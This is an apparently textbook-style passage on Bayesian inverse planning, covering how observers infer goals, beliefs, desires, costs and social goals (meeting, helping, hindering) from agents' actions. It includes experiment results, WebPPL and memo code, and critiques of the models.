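People's judgements followed this logic. They became more confident of a subgoal as the detours got longer and as the alien passed through the same square from more starting points. If a wall was in the way, they did not infer a subgoal even when every walk passed through the same square above it. The wall already explained the route, so each walk was about as likely without a deliberate stop as with one. In their 2005 paper, Baker and colleagues found that confidence grew in a similar way when a cartoon mouse kept running through the same unmarked spot on its way to cheese.

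The correlations with people's judgements in the three experiments were:

| Goal prior | During the walk (1) | Looking back (2) | Predicting a new walk (3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1, one fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| M2, changing goal | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| M3, possible subgoal | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| H, latest move only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

M1 failed in Experiment 3 because it always predicts the direct route. Baker and colleagues had to extend M2 and H for this task. Both models treated each detour as an arbitrary change of goal, so they predicted more of these changes on the next walk.

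### Noise, a change of mind or an errand

If a goal prior leaves out an agent's real goal, the observer has to explain the agent's behaviour some other way, usually as noise. In Experiment 1, the best-fitting α was 0.5 for M1, 2.0 for M2 and 2.5 for M3. From the same clips, an observer using M1 would think the figures much clumsier than an observer using M3 would. A low estimate of α may therefore mean that the agent is careless, or that its goals are missing from the observer's list.

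More data can separate these explanations, though it can't separate α from the scale of the utilities in the previous section. If the woman in the street was posting a letter, she may well stop at the same postbox tomorrow, but if she was walking erratically, her next detour could be anywhere.

M1, M2 and M3 all leave out some familiar goals. Schachner and Carey (2013), in *Reasoning about 'irrational' actions*, argue that when people can't explain a deliberate movement, they see the movement itself as the goal, as they might with a dance or a ritual. A dancer who circles the floor and ends where she began has no destination that would explain her route. M3 could add one stop on the way, but it would still treat most of the dance as noise. Goals can also be combined. In an example from Blokpoel's *How action understanding can be rational, Bayesian and tractable*, a mother sees her son eat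 a candy bar and concludes that he is hungry and also wants something sweet. The maze models can't represent a figure that wants two things at once, although goals written as logical conditions, which come up later with keys and doors, can.

Even "the figure wants to reach A" is ambiguous, like Tom's walk to the Italian restaurant. The letter A stays in the top right corner, so the figure might want the thing marked A or just to be in the corner. Woo (2023), in *Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches*, reports that three-month-olds can learn which kind of goal a particular person has. They learned that her goal was an object if they had seen her reach for it wherever it was, and a place if they had seen her reach there whatever was in it.

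The models' measure of efficiency is also questionable, because they give every figure the same movement costs, while people differ in how they walk. Experiments in *Beyond rationality* (2020) suggest that observers quickly learn an agent's habitual extra movements and discount them. People explained extra movement by a goal when it was inefficient for that particular agent, even if another agent's equally long path would have needed no such explanation. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (2021) adds limits and noise to the planning itself, so a detour can also come from a bad plan for reaching an ordinary goal.

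### The figures' actual goals

The figures had no goals of their own, but for each path in Experiment 1, Baker and colleagues chose which letter the figure was heading for, then whether it would go round the wall or through the gap. Some figures were therefore heading for B from the start and took the long way round. Participants who watched one of these figures pass the gap thought it probably wanted A or C. When it turned towards B, they quickly switched to B, and under M2, a change of goal explained the turn.

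That was a sensible inference from the path, but the path was generated without any change of goal. An observer who trusted M2 because it agreed so well with people would have been wrong, for much of the walk, about where the figure was going.

Baker and colleagues also calculated how well each model explained the paths, without using people's ratings. M2 was the best model of both the paths and the ratings in the first two experiments, and M3 was the best model of both in the third. Baker and colleagues suggest that people choose the kind of goal that best explains the behaviour they have seen. Judgements made this way look reasonable but can still be wrong. In Experiment 1, M2 explained the paths better than the other three models, even though the experimenters had given each figure one destination and never changed it.

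*Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Baker, 2012) says that observers expect other people to act more or less rationally in particular situations, without claiming that people always do. The ratings test this expectation but don't show how observers arrive at it. As the 2009 paper notes, they might be applying a theory of rational action or imagining what they would do themselves. The instructions also told participants that the circle was an intelligent alien with somewhere to go. Everyday observers often lack this information, and someone who found the same trail in the sand would first have to decide whether whatever made it had been heading anywhere.

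## A student and the food trucks: desires inferred with beliefs

*Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) extends inverse planning to agents who see only part of the scene. The observer infers what an agent believes along with what it wants, so it can recognise when someone turns round because they have found something out. The figures in the maze already knew where everything was, so the observer had to explain a turn by a change of goal, an errand or a mistake.

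In the main example, a student leaves his office to buy lunch. Three food trucks visit the campus, one Korean (K), one Lebanese (L) and one Mexican (M), but there are only two parking spots, and a spot may be empty. The student can see K in the near spot, but a building hides the far spot. He walks past K and around the building, sees L, then turns back and eats at K.

People who watched this walk judged that the student liked the Mexican truck best, the Korean one second and the Lebanese one least. They also thought he had expected to find the Mexican truck behind the building. They inferred that his goal was a truck that never appeared. The maze models couldn't make this inference because their goals were places in the maze. The maze model with changing goals would probably infer that he first wanted the far truck and then switched to wanting the near one.

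### What the student sees, believes and does

The model treats the student as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard way to describe planning with incomplete information. His utility function assigns a number to eating at each truck and subtracts a small amount for every step. His belief is a probability distribution over the possible arrangements of trucks. His utilities stay the same for the whole walk, so in the model he turns round because his belief has changed.

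At each step, the model first computes what the student can see, which is everything in his line of sight in any direction. It then uses Bayes' rule to update his belief from what he sees. If he sees K in the near spot, the far spot could still hold L, M or nothing. Seeing L there later rules out the other two. Finally, he chooses an action by the softmax rule, with expected utilities that depend on his current belief. His planning includes the value of finding things out, because he can foresee that he will choose differently after looking.

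The observer runs all of this in reverse. For a single action, Baker and colleagues write

Pr(B, D, P, S | A) ∝ Pr(A | B₁, D) × Pr(B₁ | P, B₀) × Pr(P | S) × Pr(B₀, D, S)

A is the action, D the agent's desires, P what it perceives and S the situation. B₀ is its belief before it perceives anything, B₁ is its belief afterwards, and B stands for both. The last term is the observer's prior, and the other three, from right to left, represent seeing, updating and planning. In an earlier version of the model that Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum published in 2011, each step the agent took lowered its utility by 1, and each truck could have one of seven utilities from −20 to 100. That gives 343 possible utility functions, and the observer considers each with many possible initial beliefs.

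A small example shows why turning back matters. Suppose the observer thinks the student's favourite truck is equally likely to be L or M. His favourite is worth 5 more to him than K, and the other is worth 3 less than K. If he thinks L and M are equally likely to be at the far spot, he has the same reason to walk past K whichever he prefers, so the odds stay even. Then he sees L. With α at 1 and no difference in walking costs, he would turn back 95% of the time if M was his favourite, but less than 1% of the time if L was. Turning back therefore raises the probability that he wanted M from 50% to 99%. If the far spot had been empty, he would have gone back to K either way, and the observer would have learned nothing about which truck he had hoped for.

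### Ratings of desires and beliefs

In Experiment 1, 17 people from MIT watched short animations of walks like this one. They rated how much the student liked each truck and how strongly he had believed, before setting off, that the far spot held L, M or nothing. Baker and colleagues excluded one participant who hadn't understood the instructions. They varied the trucks, the buildings, the starting point and the path to create 78 scenarios, and analysed the 73 in which some combination of belief and desire would make the path rational.

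In Experiment 2, 176 participants recruited online in the United States instead saw 19 drawings of an agent's path with the food carts hidden. They knew that the agent preferred the Afghani cart (A) to the Burmese one (B), and both to the Colombian one (C). Each cart was in one of three places (north, west or east), and A and B might be closed. Participants rated how likely each of the six possible arrangements was.

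On one path, the agent sees the north spot, walks far enough to see the west spot, then returns to the north and eats there. Participants overwhelmingly chose the arrangement with B in the north, A in the west and C in the east, which matched the model's inference. The north cart can't be A, because the agent would have stayed if it were open and wouldn't have come back if it were closed. It can't be C either, because he would have checked the east before settling for C, so it must be B. If the west cart had been C, he would have gone on to look for A in the east, so the west cart must be A, and closed.

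Baker and colleagues compared the full model with three rivals. TrueBelief assumes that the agent already knows where everything is, as the maze models did. NoCost assumes that walking is free, so a long detour to look behind a building is no evidence of a strong desire. MotionHeuristic leaves out mental states and predicts the ratings from the agent's movements towards each spot. Its weights, 10 in the first experiment and 48 in the second, come from fitting the ratings themselves. The models' correlations with average ratings, on scenarios held back from the fitting, were:

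| Model | Desires (1) | Beliefs (1) | Cart positions (2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| TrueBelief | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| NoCost | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| MotionHeuristic | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

MotionHeuristic matched the full model on beliefs, so the belief column alone is poor evidence that people reason about an agent's plans. However, MotionHeuristic's predictions mostly fell into two clusters with little variation inside each, and it was the worst of the four models on desires.

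The 0.91 for desires is weaker evidence for the model than it looks. The 73 scenarios fall into seven types, such as "goes straight to the near truck" and "looks, then comes back". Desire ratings varied mostly between types, and within a type they were almost unrelated to the model's predictions (a partial correlation of 0.07). The experiment is therefore closer to seven tests of the model's desire predictions than to 73. For beliefs, the partial correlation was 0.28, so the model captured some of the effect of the exact layout.

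The 2011 paper appears to analyse the same ratings. It left out the clips that stopped partway, because many participants had found them confusing. It also tested a rival model in which the student's belief never changes, whatever he sees. Its correlation with people's belief ratings was 0.39, compared with 0.76 for the full model, because it could explain a change of direction only by assuming very odd initial beliefs.

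The utility function in the food-truck model covers trucks and steps but not curiosity. Baker and colleagues note that people might describe the student's immediate goal as finding out what was behind the building. The model produces the same behaviour without such a goal, because information helps him get a better lunch. If the building had a window nearer than the corner, he might well look through that instead. To test whether he also values knowing for its own sake, one could park his favourite truck in front of him. He will usually stop there if he only wants lunch, but he may still look behind the building if he is curious.

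### The product of belief and desire

In Experiment 2, participants knew what the agent liked. Usually an observer has to infer both desires and beliefs from actions, and the inference about one depends on the inference about the other. The 2011 paper gives the example of Harold, who walks across campus to the library and finds it locked. He may have thought it was open, or he may have been almost sure it was closed but badly needed a book. The second explanation seems more likely at midnight on a Saturday than at noon on a Tuesday. If he is carrying a book due the next day, he may have known the library was closed and come to use the night drop box.

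The student's walk has the same ambiguity. Suppose that looking round the corner adds 2 to the cost of his lunch wherever he ends up eating, and that he will go back to K if M isn't there. The walk is worth it when

(probability that M is there) × (extra utility of M over K) > 2

If he is 90% sure that M is there, he only has to like it about 2.2 more than K. If he thinks the chance is 25%, he has to like it over 8 more. The walk is therefore evidence that the product of his belief and the extra utility is large, but not that his desire is strong. A student with a belief of 0.9 and an extra utility of 5 has a product of 4.5, and so does a student with a belief of 0.25 and an extra utility of 18. With α at 1, both go to look 92% of the time, so the observer can't tell them apart from this choice, however often she sees it.

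The observer's program has to consider beliefs and desires together:

```
var act = function(belief, extra) {
  return Infer({ model() {
    var option = uniformDraw(['look', 'eat at K']);
    factor(option === 'look' ? belief * extra - 2 : 0);
    return option;
  }});
};

Infer({ model() {
  var belief = uniformDraw([0.25, 0.9]);
  var extra = uniformDraw([4, 12]);
  observe(act(belief, extra), 'look');
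  return {belief: belief, extra: extra};
}});
```

It gives these results:

| Belief that M is there | Extra utility of M | Product | Probability of looking | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 4 | 1 | 0.27 | 10% |
| 0.25 | 12 | 3 | 0.73 | 26% |
| 0.9 | 4 | 3.6 | 0.83 | 29% |
| 0.9 | 12 | 10.8 | 0.99+ | 35% |

Seeing the student look raises the probability of the stronger desire from 50% to 61%. If the observer then learns that he thought M had only a 25% chance of being there, the probability rises to 73%. If she learns instead that he was 90% sure, it falls to 55%, because his confidence already explains most of the walk. In the same way, learning that someone had a false belief can make other explanations less likely, including temptation, as in the later donut shop example.

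Some further observations don't help distinguish a student with a belief of 0.9 and an extra utility of 5 from one with a belief of 0.25 and an extra utility of 18. Both would turn back if they found that M wasn't there. Moving the far spot further away doesn't help either. If going to look lowered utility by 4, both would go 62% of the time, because belief times extra utility is still 4.5 for each. A longer walk shows that this product is larger, but not whether the belief or the extra utility is larger.

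The observer could learn more by watching the student on a day when M is parked in plain sight beyond K. In both cases he would then be certain that M is there, so she could measure his desire directly. The first student would accept a utility loss of up to 5 from extra walking to reach M, and the second up to 18. Once she knows his desire, she can infer his belief from his walks to the hidden spot.

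His reaction to seeing the far spot may also help. Suppose his feelings reflect the difference between what he expected and what he got. If M is missing, both students lose an expected gain of 4.5 and should be equally disappointed. But if M is there, the first gains only 0.5 more than he expected, while the second gains 13.5 more and should be delighted. Surprise can also help distinguish the students, since the first gives an empty spot a probability of at most 10%, while the second may give it as much as 75%.

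People do use reactions like these. Wu, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *Rational inference of beliefs and desires from emotional expressions*, found that participants could infer an agent's desires from her emotional reactions in every condition. When she had only watched the outcome rather than caused it, how well they inferred her beliefs depended on whether they also saw her reaction to the outcome she had expected. Wu and Schulz (2017), in *Inferring Beliefs and Desires From Emotional Reactions to Anticipated and Observed Events*, tested 122 children with an average age of five. When a character's expression stayed positive or negative from the expected outcome to the observed one, the children could infer her desires but not consistently her beliefs. Adults inferred both in all conditions.

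The observer could also ask the student, or someone who knows him. In *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind*, Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024) use joint inference of goals, beliefs and plans to model how people interpret statements about someone else's beliefs.

### Costs and competence

The calculation above assumed that the observer knew the walk cost 2. But the same walk may be easy for one student and painful for another. Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues (2016), in *The Naïve Utility Calculus*, propose that from an early age people expect others to choose the plan with the highest utility, where

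utility of a plan = reward − cost

By default, rewards come from outcomes and costs from actions. The calculus is "naïve" because it describes people's everyday theory of how others decide, which may differ from how people actually decide.

Splitting utility into reward and cost explains why some choices reveal more about desires than others. If a girl climbs a tree at a cost of 8 to get an apple, the apple is probably worth more than 8 to her. If she picks one up from the grass at a cost of 1, it might be worth 2 or 20. A refusal reveals more when the cost is low. Leaving an apple on the grass shows that she hardly wants it, but she might leave one at the top of the tree only because of the climb.

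This is also why incompetence and lack of desire can look alike. Suppose the girl leaves the apple in the tree. Perhaps the apple is worth 6 to her, but she is a poor climber and the effort subtracts 8 from her utility. Or perhaps the apple is worth only 1 and the effort subtracts 3. The utility of climbing is −2 in both cases, and with α at 1 she climbs 12% of the time. An observer who assumes that the poor climber climbs as well as other children will wrongly conclude that she doesn't care about the apple. Offering the girl a ladder would help distinguish the two cases, because the poor climber would then probably fetch the apple.

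Gweon, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues found in *Children’s understanding of the costs and rewards underlying rational action* that five-year-olds can infer what someone prefers from how hard each option is to get, and what someone is able to do from what they prefer. In one experiment, a puppet chose crackers when crackers and cookies were equally far away, and cookies when the cookies were closer. The puppet had chosen each treat once, but children concluded that it preferred crackers. In another, one puppet liked crackers more than cookies and a second liked both equally. With the crackers on a high box and the cookies on a low one, both took cookies. When asked which puppet couldn't climb, children picked the one that preferred crackers, although neither had tried. The other puppet had no reason to climb, so its choice was no evidence about its ability.

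Even two-year-olds seem to make a simple version of this distinction. They watched one puppet make a toy play music on the first try and another succeed only after several. When both puppets refused to help a parent with the toy, the toddlers judged the less competent one nicer, presumably because helping would have taken it more effort. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues warn that adults may make such judgements too readily, since a person who fails to help may have planned badly or may face a difficulty that nobody else knows about.

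Treating climbing as a cost and apples as a reward is an assumption, since the girl might enjoy climbing and not care about apples. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues suggest that people consider whether an action is rewarding in itself only when the default explanation fails, much as they may see a dance as its own goal when it has no other apparent purpose.

### Not knowing what one likes

People can also be wrong about their own rewards and costs. Someone who orders an unfamiliar dish may hate it, so the order shows only what they expected. Such an agent maximises expected reward minus expected cost, and its choices should become more stable with experience. Jara-Ettinger, Floyd and colleagues (2017), in *Children understand that agents maximize expected utilities*, tested whether four- and five-year-olds understand this, with 16 children in each condition.

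In the first four experiments, two puppets chose the same unusual fruit, such as a rambutan. In Experiment 1, one puppet had tasted the fruits before and the other had not. One then said "Yum!" and the other "Yuck!", and children had to say which puppet said which. In the last three experiments, the food was behind two doors, with a long flight of stairs behind one of them. In Experiment 5, both puppets chose a tomato at the top of the stairs over corn at ground level, but only one had looked behind the doors first. That puppet knew about the climb when it chose, so only its choice was good evidence that it loved tomatoes.

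| Experiment | Question | Expected answer | Children who gave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Who said "Yum!" and who said "Yuck!"? | The experienced puppet said "Yum!" | 16 of 16 |
| 2 | Who hadn't tasted the fruit before? | The one that said "Yuck!" | 24 of 32, over two runs |
| 3 | Who changed her mind? | The inexperienced one | 15 of 16 |
| 4 | Who hadn't tasted the fruit before? | The one that switched | 13 of 16 |
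| 5 | Who really likes tomatoes? | The one that knew about the stairs | 14 of 16 |
| 6 | Who didn't know about the stairs? | The one that chose the door with the climb | 14 of 16 |
| 7 | Who changed her choice? | The one that discovered the stairs | 13 of 16 |

Experiments 5 to 7 had control conditions to rule out simpler strategies, such as picking whichever puppet had been more active. In these control conditions, 9, 10 and 8 of the 16 children, respectively, gave the answer that the simpler strategy predicted, which is close to chance. But no difference between the main and control conditions was statistically significant, and groups of 16 are too small to show that the children were guessing. The evidence is stronger for rewards than for costs.

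Jara-Ettinger and colleagues use the control condition of Experiment 5 to argue against another explanation, that children follow a rule that ignorant people always get things wrong. In this condition, the stairs were in front of the corn and both puppets again chose the tomato. Under the rule, the ignorant puppet must have thought the tomato was up the stairs and wanted it anyway, so children should have said that this puppet really liked tomatoes. Instead, they chose each puppet about equally often. Adults did pick the ignorant puppet, but expected-utility reasoning can also explain their answer, because the informed puppet may only have been avoiding the stairs. The children's responses therefore count against the rule but also show a limit to their reasoning about expected utility. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues suggest that the control was harder because the informed puppet's choice had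 several possible explanations.

Unlike the inexperienced puppet, the student in the food-truck model always knows how much he would enjoy each lunch, though he may be wrong about where the trucks are. If a real student had never eaten at the Mexican truck, his walk round the building would be evidence of how much he expected to like the food, and he might change his mind after trying it.

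## Meeting, helping and hindering: goals about other agents

The food truck stays where it parked, so the student only had to find out where it was, but someone who wants to meet a friend has to predict a choice the friend hasn't made yet. In Chandra and colleagues' introductory example for memo, Zoe wants to find Ali after work but doesn't know which bar he will pick. Her goal is easy to write as a utility of 10 if they end up in the same bar and 0 if they don't. To act on it, she needs a model of how Ali chooses, so the program that represents her has to include one that represents him.

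### Two programs for Zoe

Ali goes to the Fox 73% of the time and to the Crown 27%, as before. Zoe has no preference between the bars, and α is 1 for both of them.

```
var ali = function() {
  return Infer({ model() {
    var bar = uniformDraw(['Fox', 'Crown']);
    factor(bar === 'Fox' ? 1 : 0);
    return bar;
  }});
};

var zoe = function(worth) {
  return Infer({ model() {
    var bar = uniformDraw(['Fox', 'Crown']);
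    factor(expectation(ali(), function(aliBar) {
      return aliBar === bar ? worth : 0;
    }));
    return bar;
  }});
};
```

Zoe's program evaluates each of her options by averaging over Ali's choice. With `worth` at 10, the Fox has an expected utility of 7.3 and the Crown 2.7, so she goes to the Fox 99% of the time. They meet on about 73% of evenings. She can't do much better, because Ali goes to the Crown on 27% of evenings whatever she wants.

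A shorter program looks just as reasonable:

```
var evening = function(worth) {
  return Infer({ model() {
    var aliBar = sample(ali());
    var zoeBar = uniformDraw(['Fox', 'Crown']);
    factor(aliBar === zoeBar ? worth : 0);
    return {ali: aliBar, zoe: zoeBar};
  }});
};
```

Here `factor` reweights whole evenings, each of which already contains both choices. It multiplies the weight of every evening on which they meet by exp(10), about 22,000, and leaves the other weights unchanged. Without the reweighting they would meet by luck half the time, so with it the probability of meeting rises to 99.995%. According to Chandra and colleagues, even experienced programmers often make this mistake.

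The faulty program sends Zoe to the Fox on only 73% of evenings, and these are almost exactly the evenings when Ali is there, as if she knew where he had gone. Suppose she also likes the Crown better than the Fox by 1. The faulty program then sends Ali to the Fox only 50% of the time, although nothing about him has changed, because her taste gives extra weight to evenings when both of them are in the Crown. In the correct program he still goes to the Fox 73% of the time, and she goes there on 97% of evenings because finding him matters more to her than which bar she is in.

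Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and Tenenbaum's *Theories of Mind as Languages of Thought for Thought about Thought*, an earlier version of the argument, calls this kind of bug "perpetration confusion", meaning confusion about which agent controls which choice. In that version, Zoe wants to avoid Ali, and the faulty program gives them no chance of meeting. A real Zoe doing her best to avoid him would go to the Crown and still run into him about a quarter of the time.

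### After a missed meeting

Suppose an observer thinks Zoe is equally likely to want to meet Ali or to be indifferent and pick a bar at random. The observer then hears that they missed each other. An indifferent Zoe misses him half the time. In the correct program, a Zoe who wants to meet him misses him 27% of the time, so the probability that she wanted to meet him is 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.5), or about 0.35. In the faulty program, a Zoe who wants to meet him almost never misses him, so the probability drops to about 0.0001.

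| What the observer learns | P(she wanted to meet), correct program | P(she wanted to meet), faulty program |
|---|---|---|
| They missed each other | 35% | 0.01% |
| They missed each other, and Zoe was in the Fox | 66% | 0.01% |
| They met | 59% | 67% |

In the second row, under the correct program, Zoe's evening alone in the Fox is evidence that she wanted to meet Ali, because the Fox is where she would look for him. Once the observer knows which bar she chose, Ali's absence gives no further evidence about her wishes, because they didn't affect it. Under the faulty program, his absence is nearly conclusive evidence about what she wanted.

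The error grows as the observer watches more evenings. In the faulty program, each meeting doubles the odds that Zoe wants to meet Ali and each miss divides them by about 11,000, so one miss outweighs thirteen meetings. Even if Zoe wants to meet Ali, she will miss him about one evening in four, so the observer will become increasingly certain that she doesn't care. A programmer who checked the inference only on successful meetings might not notice the error, because 59% and 67% are not very different.

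If Ali posts his location before Zoe sets out, 0.01% is the right answer, because a Zoe who wants to meet him will then fail to turn up only about once in 22,000 evenings. When an agent knows how to get something and can get it, failing to do so is strong evidence of not wanting it. The faulty program treats Zoe as if she had read the post.

### How memo rejects the faulty program

Chandra, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Domain-Specific Probabilistic Programming Language for Reasoning about Reasoning*, presented memo as a remedy for two problems: programmers find thinking about thinking confusing, and the resulting models run slowly. In memo, the correct program for Zoe is short:

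```
Zoe: thinks[
  Ali: chooses(b in Bars, wpp=exp(appeal(b)))
]
Zoe: chooses(b in Bars, wpp=exp(10 * Pr[b == Ali.b]))
```

`wpp` stands for "with probability proportional to", and `appeal` is 1 for the Fox and 0 for the Crown. Each choice belongs to a particular agent. The `thinks` block contains Zoe's model of Ali, so `Ali.b` in the last line is the bar she imagines him choosing. Ali's actual choice would need a separate line outside the block, and it could differ from the one she imagines if she were wrong about him.

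For every `chooses` line, the compiler checks that the agent knows the value of whatever determines its choice. Zoe knows what probability she assigns to Ali being in each bar, so the line above passes. If the programmer left out `Pr` and made her choice depend directly on whether `b` equals `Ali.b`, Zoe would need to know where Ali is, and the program would not run. To model Zoe as having read Ali's post, the programmer has to write `Zoe: knows(Ali.b)`. WebPPL can't make this check because its random variables don't belong to agents.

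memo also has a `wants` statement, which attaches a goal to a named agent. The food-truck student, for example, wants to be in a state where there is food. memo then looks ahead in the program to see which future states might satisfy the goal. This makes it clear whose goal it is, but `thinks`, `chooses` and the compiler's check do the work of blocking the fault, and Zoe's program doesn't use `wants` at all.

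### A language as a theory of mind

Chandra and colleagues propose that the memo language is itself a model of an adult's theory of mind. A program about Zoe describes one situation, just as a circuit diagram describes one circuit and is not a theory of electromagnetism. The language contains what all such programs share. Since any memo program could also be written in WebPPL or Python, they say the theory lies in which programs memo rejects.

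Their best evidence comes from children. memo-junior is a smaller language that keeps `knows` and `wants` but drops `thinks` and `observes`. In a well-known experiment, a child learns that a candy box contains a pencil, then predicts what a friend outside the room will expect to find in it. Three-year-olds say a pencil. memo-junior gives the same answer because it can only model the friend as knowing what is actually in the box. But it can still represent desires that differ from one's own. This fits another experiment, in which young children who preferred crackers gave broccoli to an adult who had shown that she liked it.

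The proposal also makes testable predictions. Memo-junior cannot represent Zoe's uncertainty about where Ali is, and the closest it can come is a model in which she knows. If three-year-olds reason this way, they should expect anyone who wants to meet a friend to succeed, and take a missed meeting as a sign that the person didn't want to meet.

There are reasons to doubt that memo's rules show how people think. The earlier paper acknowledges that memo's creators chose the rules to match their own intuitions and could easily change them, so an error message reflects their hypothesis and isn't evidence for it. People also easily follow stories about mind readers or love potions, which the rules exclude. Chandra and colleagues would represent such beliefs with variants of the language, but they would then need to explain how a person chooses among the variants. Other features of memo are there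 for speed. An early version handled only distributions with finitely many outcomes, and nobody would take this as a claim about human thought. It is also hard to infer much about psychology from Chandra and colleagues' finding that `knows` appears 87 times in memo's example programs and `thinks` only 43, since the difference might just reflect which examples people chose to write.

The memo language puts few limits on what a goal can be about. It requires Zoe's goal to work through her own choice, but it would accept a utility for meeting Ali, avoiding him or being in a bar with an even number of chairs. The programmer has to supply the utilities. In one demonstration, Chandra and colleagues had a language model, DeepSeek v4, write a memo program about Travis, who lives in San Diego and buys a plane ticket to visit a friend at some campus of the University of California. The program computed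 that he probably wasn't going to Irvine, but this conclusion depended on the utilities the language model had supplied, with 5 for flying to Berkeley and −2 for flying to Irvine.

### Conditioning on a meeting that hasn't happened

Tolpin and Dobkin (2021), in *Bob and Alice Go to a Bar*, question planning by conditioning on a desired future. In their example, Bob and Alice want to meet, and each goes to the first of two bars 55% of the time. Earlier treatments, including the textbook's, condition Alice's choice on the meeting, which raises her probability of going to the first bar from 55% to 60%. Tolpin and Dobkin object that if she wants to meet Bob and knows he prefers the first bar even slightly, she should always go there. The calculation treats the meeting she hopes for as one she has observed, as if she knew Bob's choice each time.

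Their second objection, which memo's check doesn't address, is that the model can't represent how much Alice wants to meet Bob. It describes her taste in bars by a probability, but treats her wish to meet him as a condition that must hold. They propose measuring this wish by a probability too, namely how often she would go to Bob's bar if she knew his plans and didn't otherwise care which bar she was in. They then condition on her whole forecast of Bob's behaviour, which gives a 55% chance that he goes to the first bar, instead of on one particular choice.

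This works out to the softmax rule with an expectation over Bob's choice, the same rule as in Zoe's correct program. The utility of meeting is the log-odds of the new probability. A utility of 10 means that Zoe would go to Ali's bar 99.995% of the time if she knew where he was. The faulty program produced the same figure, but as a prediction of what she would do without knowing.

Their "always" is too strict a test, though, since their own model fails it. If Alice would follow Bob to a known bar 90% of the time, in their model she goes to the first bar only 60% of the time, about as often as in the calculation they reject. They would reply that this isn't an error, because varied choices can be exactly what someone wants. On their view, a man who has scrambled eggs on 60% of mornings and porridge on the rest would be less happy with eggs every day. The economists interpreted Ali's evenings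 at the Crown similarly.

The example shows how hard it can be to detect a goal about another person. Zoe's wish to meet Ali affects her choice of bar only to the extent that she can predict his. If he chose by tossing a coin every evening, she would choose at random and meet him half the time, whether she wanted to find him, wanted to avoid him or didn't care. An observer couldn't tell which was true from any number of such evenings, but probably could from a few on which Ali posted his location before she set out.

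It gets harder if Ali is also predicting Zoe. Suppose he wants to avoid her as much as she wants to find him. He expects her at the Fox, so he goes to the Crown. If she foresees this, she goes to the Crown too, and if he foresees that, he goes back to the Fox. In Tolpin and Dobkin's simulations, the choices keep reversing like this with each further level of reasoning when one character strongly wants to meet and the other strongly wants to stay away. When the preferences are weaker, the choices settle down. So if an observer sees Zoe walk into the Crown, she may be avoiding Ali because she expects him at the Fox, his usual choice, or she may be pursuing him because she thinks he is hiding at the Crown. To tell which, the observer would have to know how many steps ahead she is thinking.

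### Utilities about another agent's utility

Zoe needs a model of Ali to find him, but her utility function mentions only where he is. She would get her 10 even if he was miserable to see her. Someone who wants to help him needs his utilities inside her own. Ullman, Baker and colleagues (2009), in *Help or Hinder*, wrote such a goal for two figures in a maze, called Large and Small. With their symbols adapted, Large's utility function is

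U_Large(s, a) = ρ × E[U_Small(s, a')] − cost(a)

The expectation is over Small's action a', which Large predicts with a model of Small's planning. If ρ is positive, Large gains when Small does and will try to help. If ρ is negative, Large gains when Small loses and will hinder. The size of ρ sets how much Large cares about Small compared with the effort of moving. Small's program is simpler, because Small wants an object and doesn't consider Large's goals.

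The formula isn't tied to particular actions, so pushing, blocking or clearing a path can each count as help. The same push can be help or hindrance, depending on what the other agent wants. Suppose Large pushes Small one square towards a flower, and the observer knows neither figure's goal. Small may want the flower or a tree, and Large may want to help or hinder, with all four combinations equally likely at first. Suppose also that the push has a probability of 0.8 if it suits Large's purpose and 0.1 if it doesn't. The observer now thinks that Large is probably either helping a Small that wants the flower or hindering one that wants the tree, but the probability of helping is still 50%. If Small then takes a step that is five times as likely if it wants the flower as if it wants the tree, the probability that Large was helping rises to 76%, although Large hasn't moved again.

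The observer can't tell from Large's behaviour alone how much Large cares about Small and how much Small wants the flower. Doubling ρ and halving Small's utilities leaves U_Large unchanged, so Large acts the same whether it cares a lot about a Small that mildly wants the flower or only a little about one that wants it badly. The observer may be able to learn how much Small wants the flower by seeing how far Small will walk for it on its own.

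### Helpers, hinderers and ten motion cues

Ullman and colleagues tested the model on 20 adults. They made 24 animated scenarios in a maze with a flower and a tree, half of them with a movable boulder. Large could push both Small and the boulder, and its moves always worked. Small couldn't push anything, and its moves failed about 40% of the time. Participants saw each 16-frame scenario stop at three earlier points and at the end, which made 96 clips. After each clip they chose one goal for Large: reaching the flower, reaching the tree, helping Small or hindering Small.

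In one scenario, Large moved over both objects, so it might have wanted either of them. It then stepped down and blocked Small's path, which participants took as strong evidence of hindering. In another, Large moved the boulder out of Small's way, pushed Small onto the flower and left it there.

The rival model used no goals or plans. It predicted people's judgements from ten visual cues, such as how far Large had just moved, its distance from Small, and each figure's distance from the flower and the tree. Ullman and colleagues set the weights of these cues by fitting them to the judgements themselves. The two models' overall correlations with people's judgements were fairly close, at 0.83 for inverse planning and 0.77 for the cues, but they did well on different goals:

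| Large's goal | Inverse planning | Motion cues |
|---|---|---|
| Flower | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Tree | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Help | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| Hinder | 0.81 | 0.66 |

The cue model detected that Large had some social goal as accurately as inverse planning did, apparently from Large's movement away from both objects. It was poor at distinguishing helping from hindering, with a correlation of 0.44 compared with 0.73 for inverse planning. In many clips where people were confident that Large was helping, or that it was hindering, the cue model gave the two goals similar probabilities. It also transferred poorly between scenarios with and without a boulder. Its correlation was 0.42 on scenarios with a boulder when its weights were fitted to those without one, and 0.36 in the reverse case.

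The list of cues may explain part of this. It included Small's distance from each object but not whether Small had just moved closer, which seems an obvious cue to helping. A better list might have narrowed the gap, but it still wouldn't identify which object Small wanted, and a push towards the flower is only helpful if Small wants the flower. The planning model also had some advantage, because Ullman and colleagues chose the ranges of its parameters to fit the clips well.

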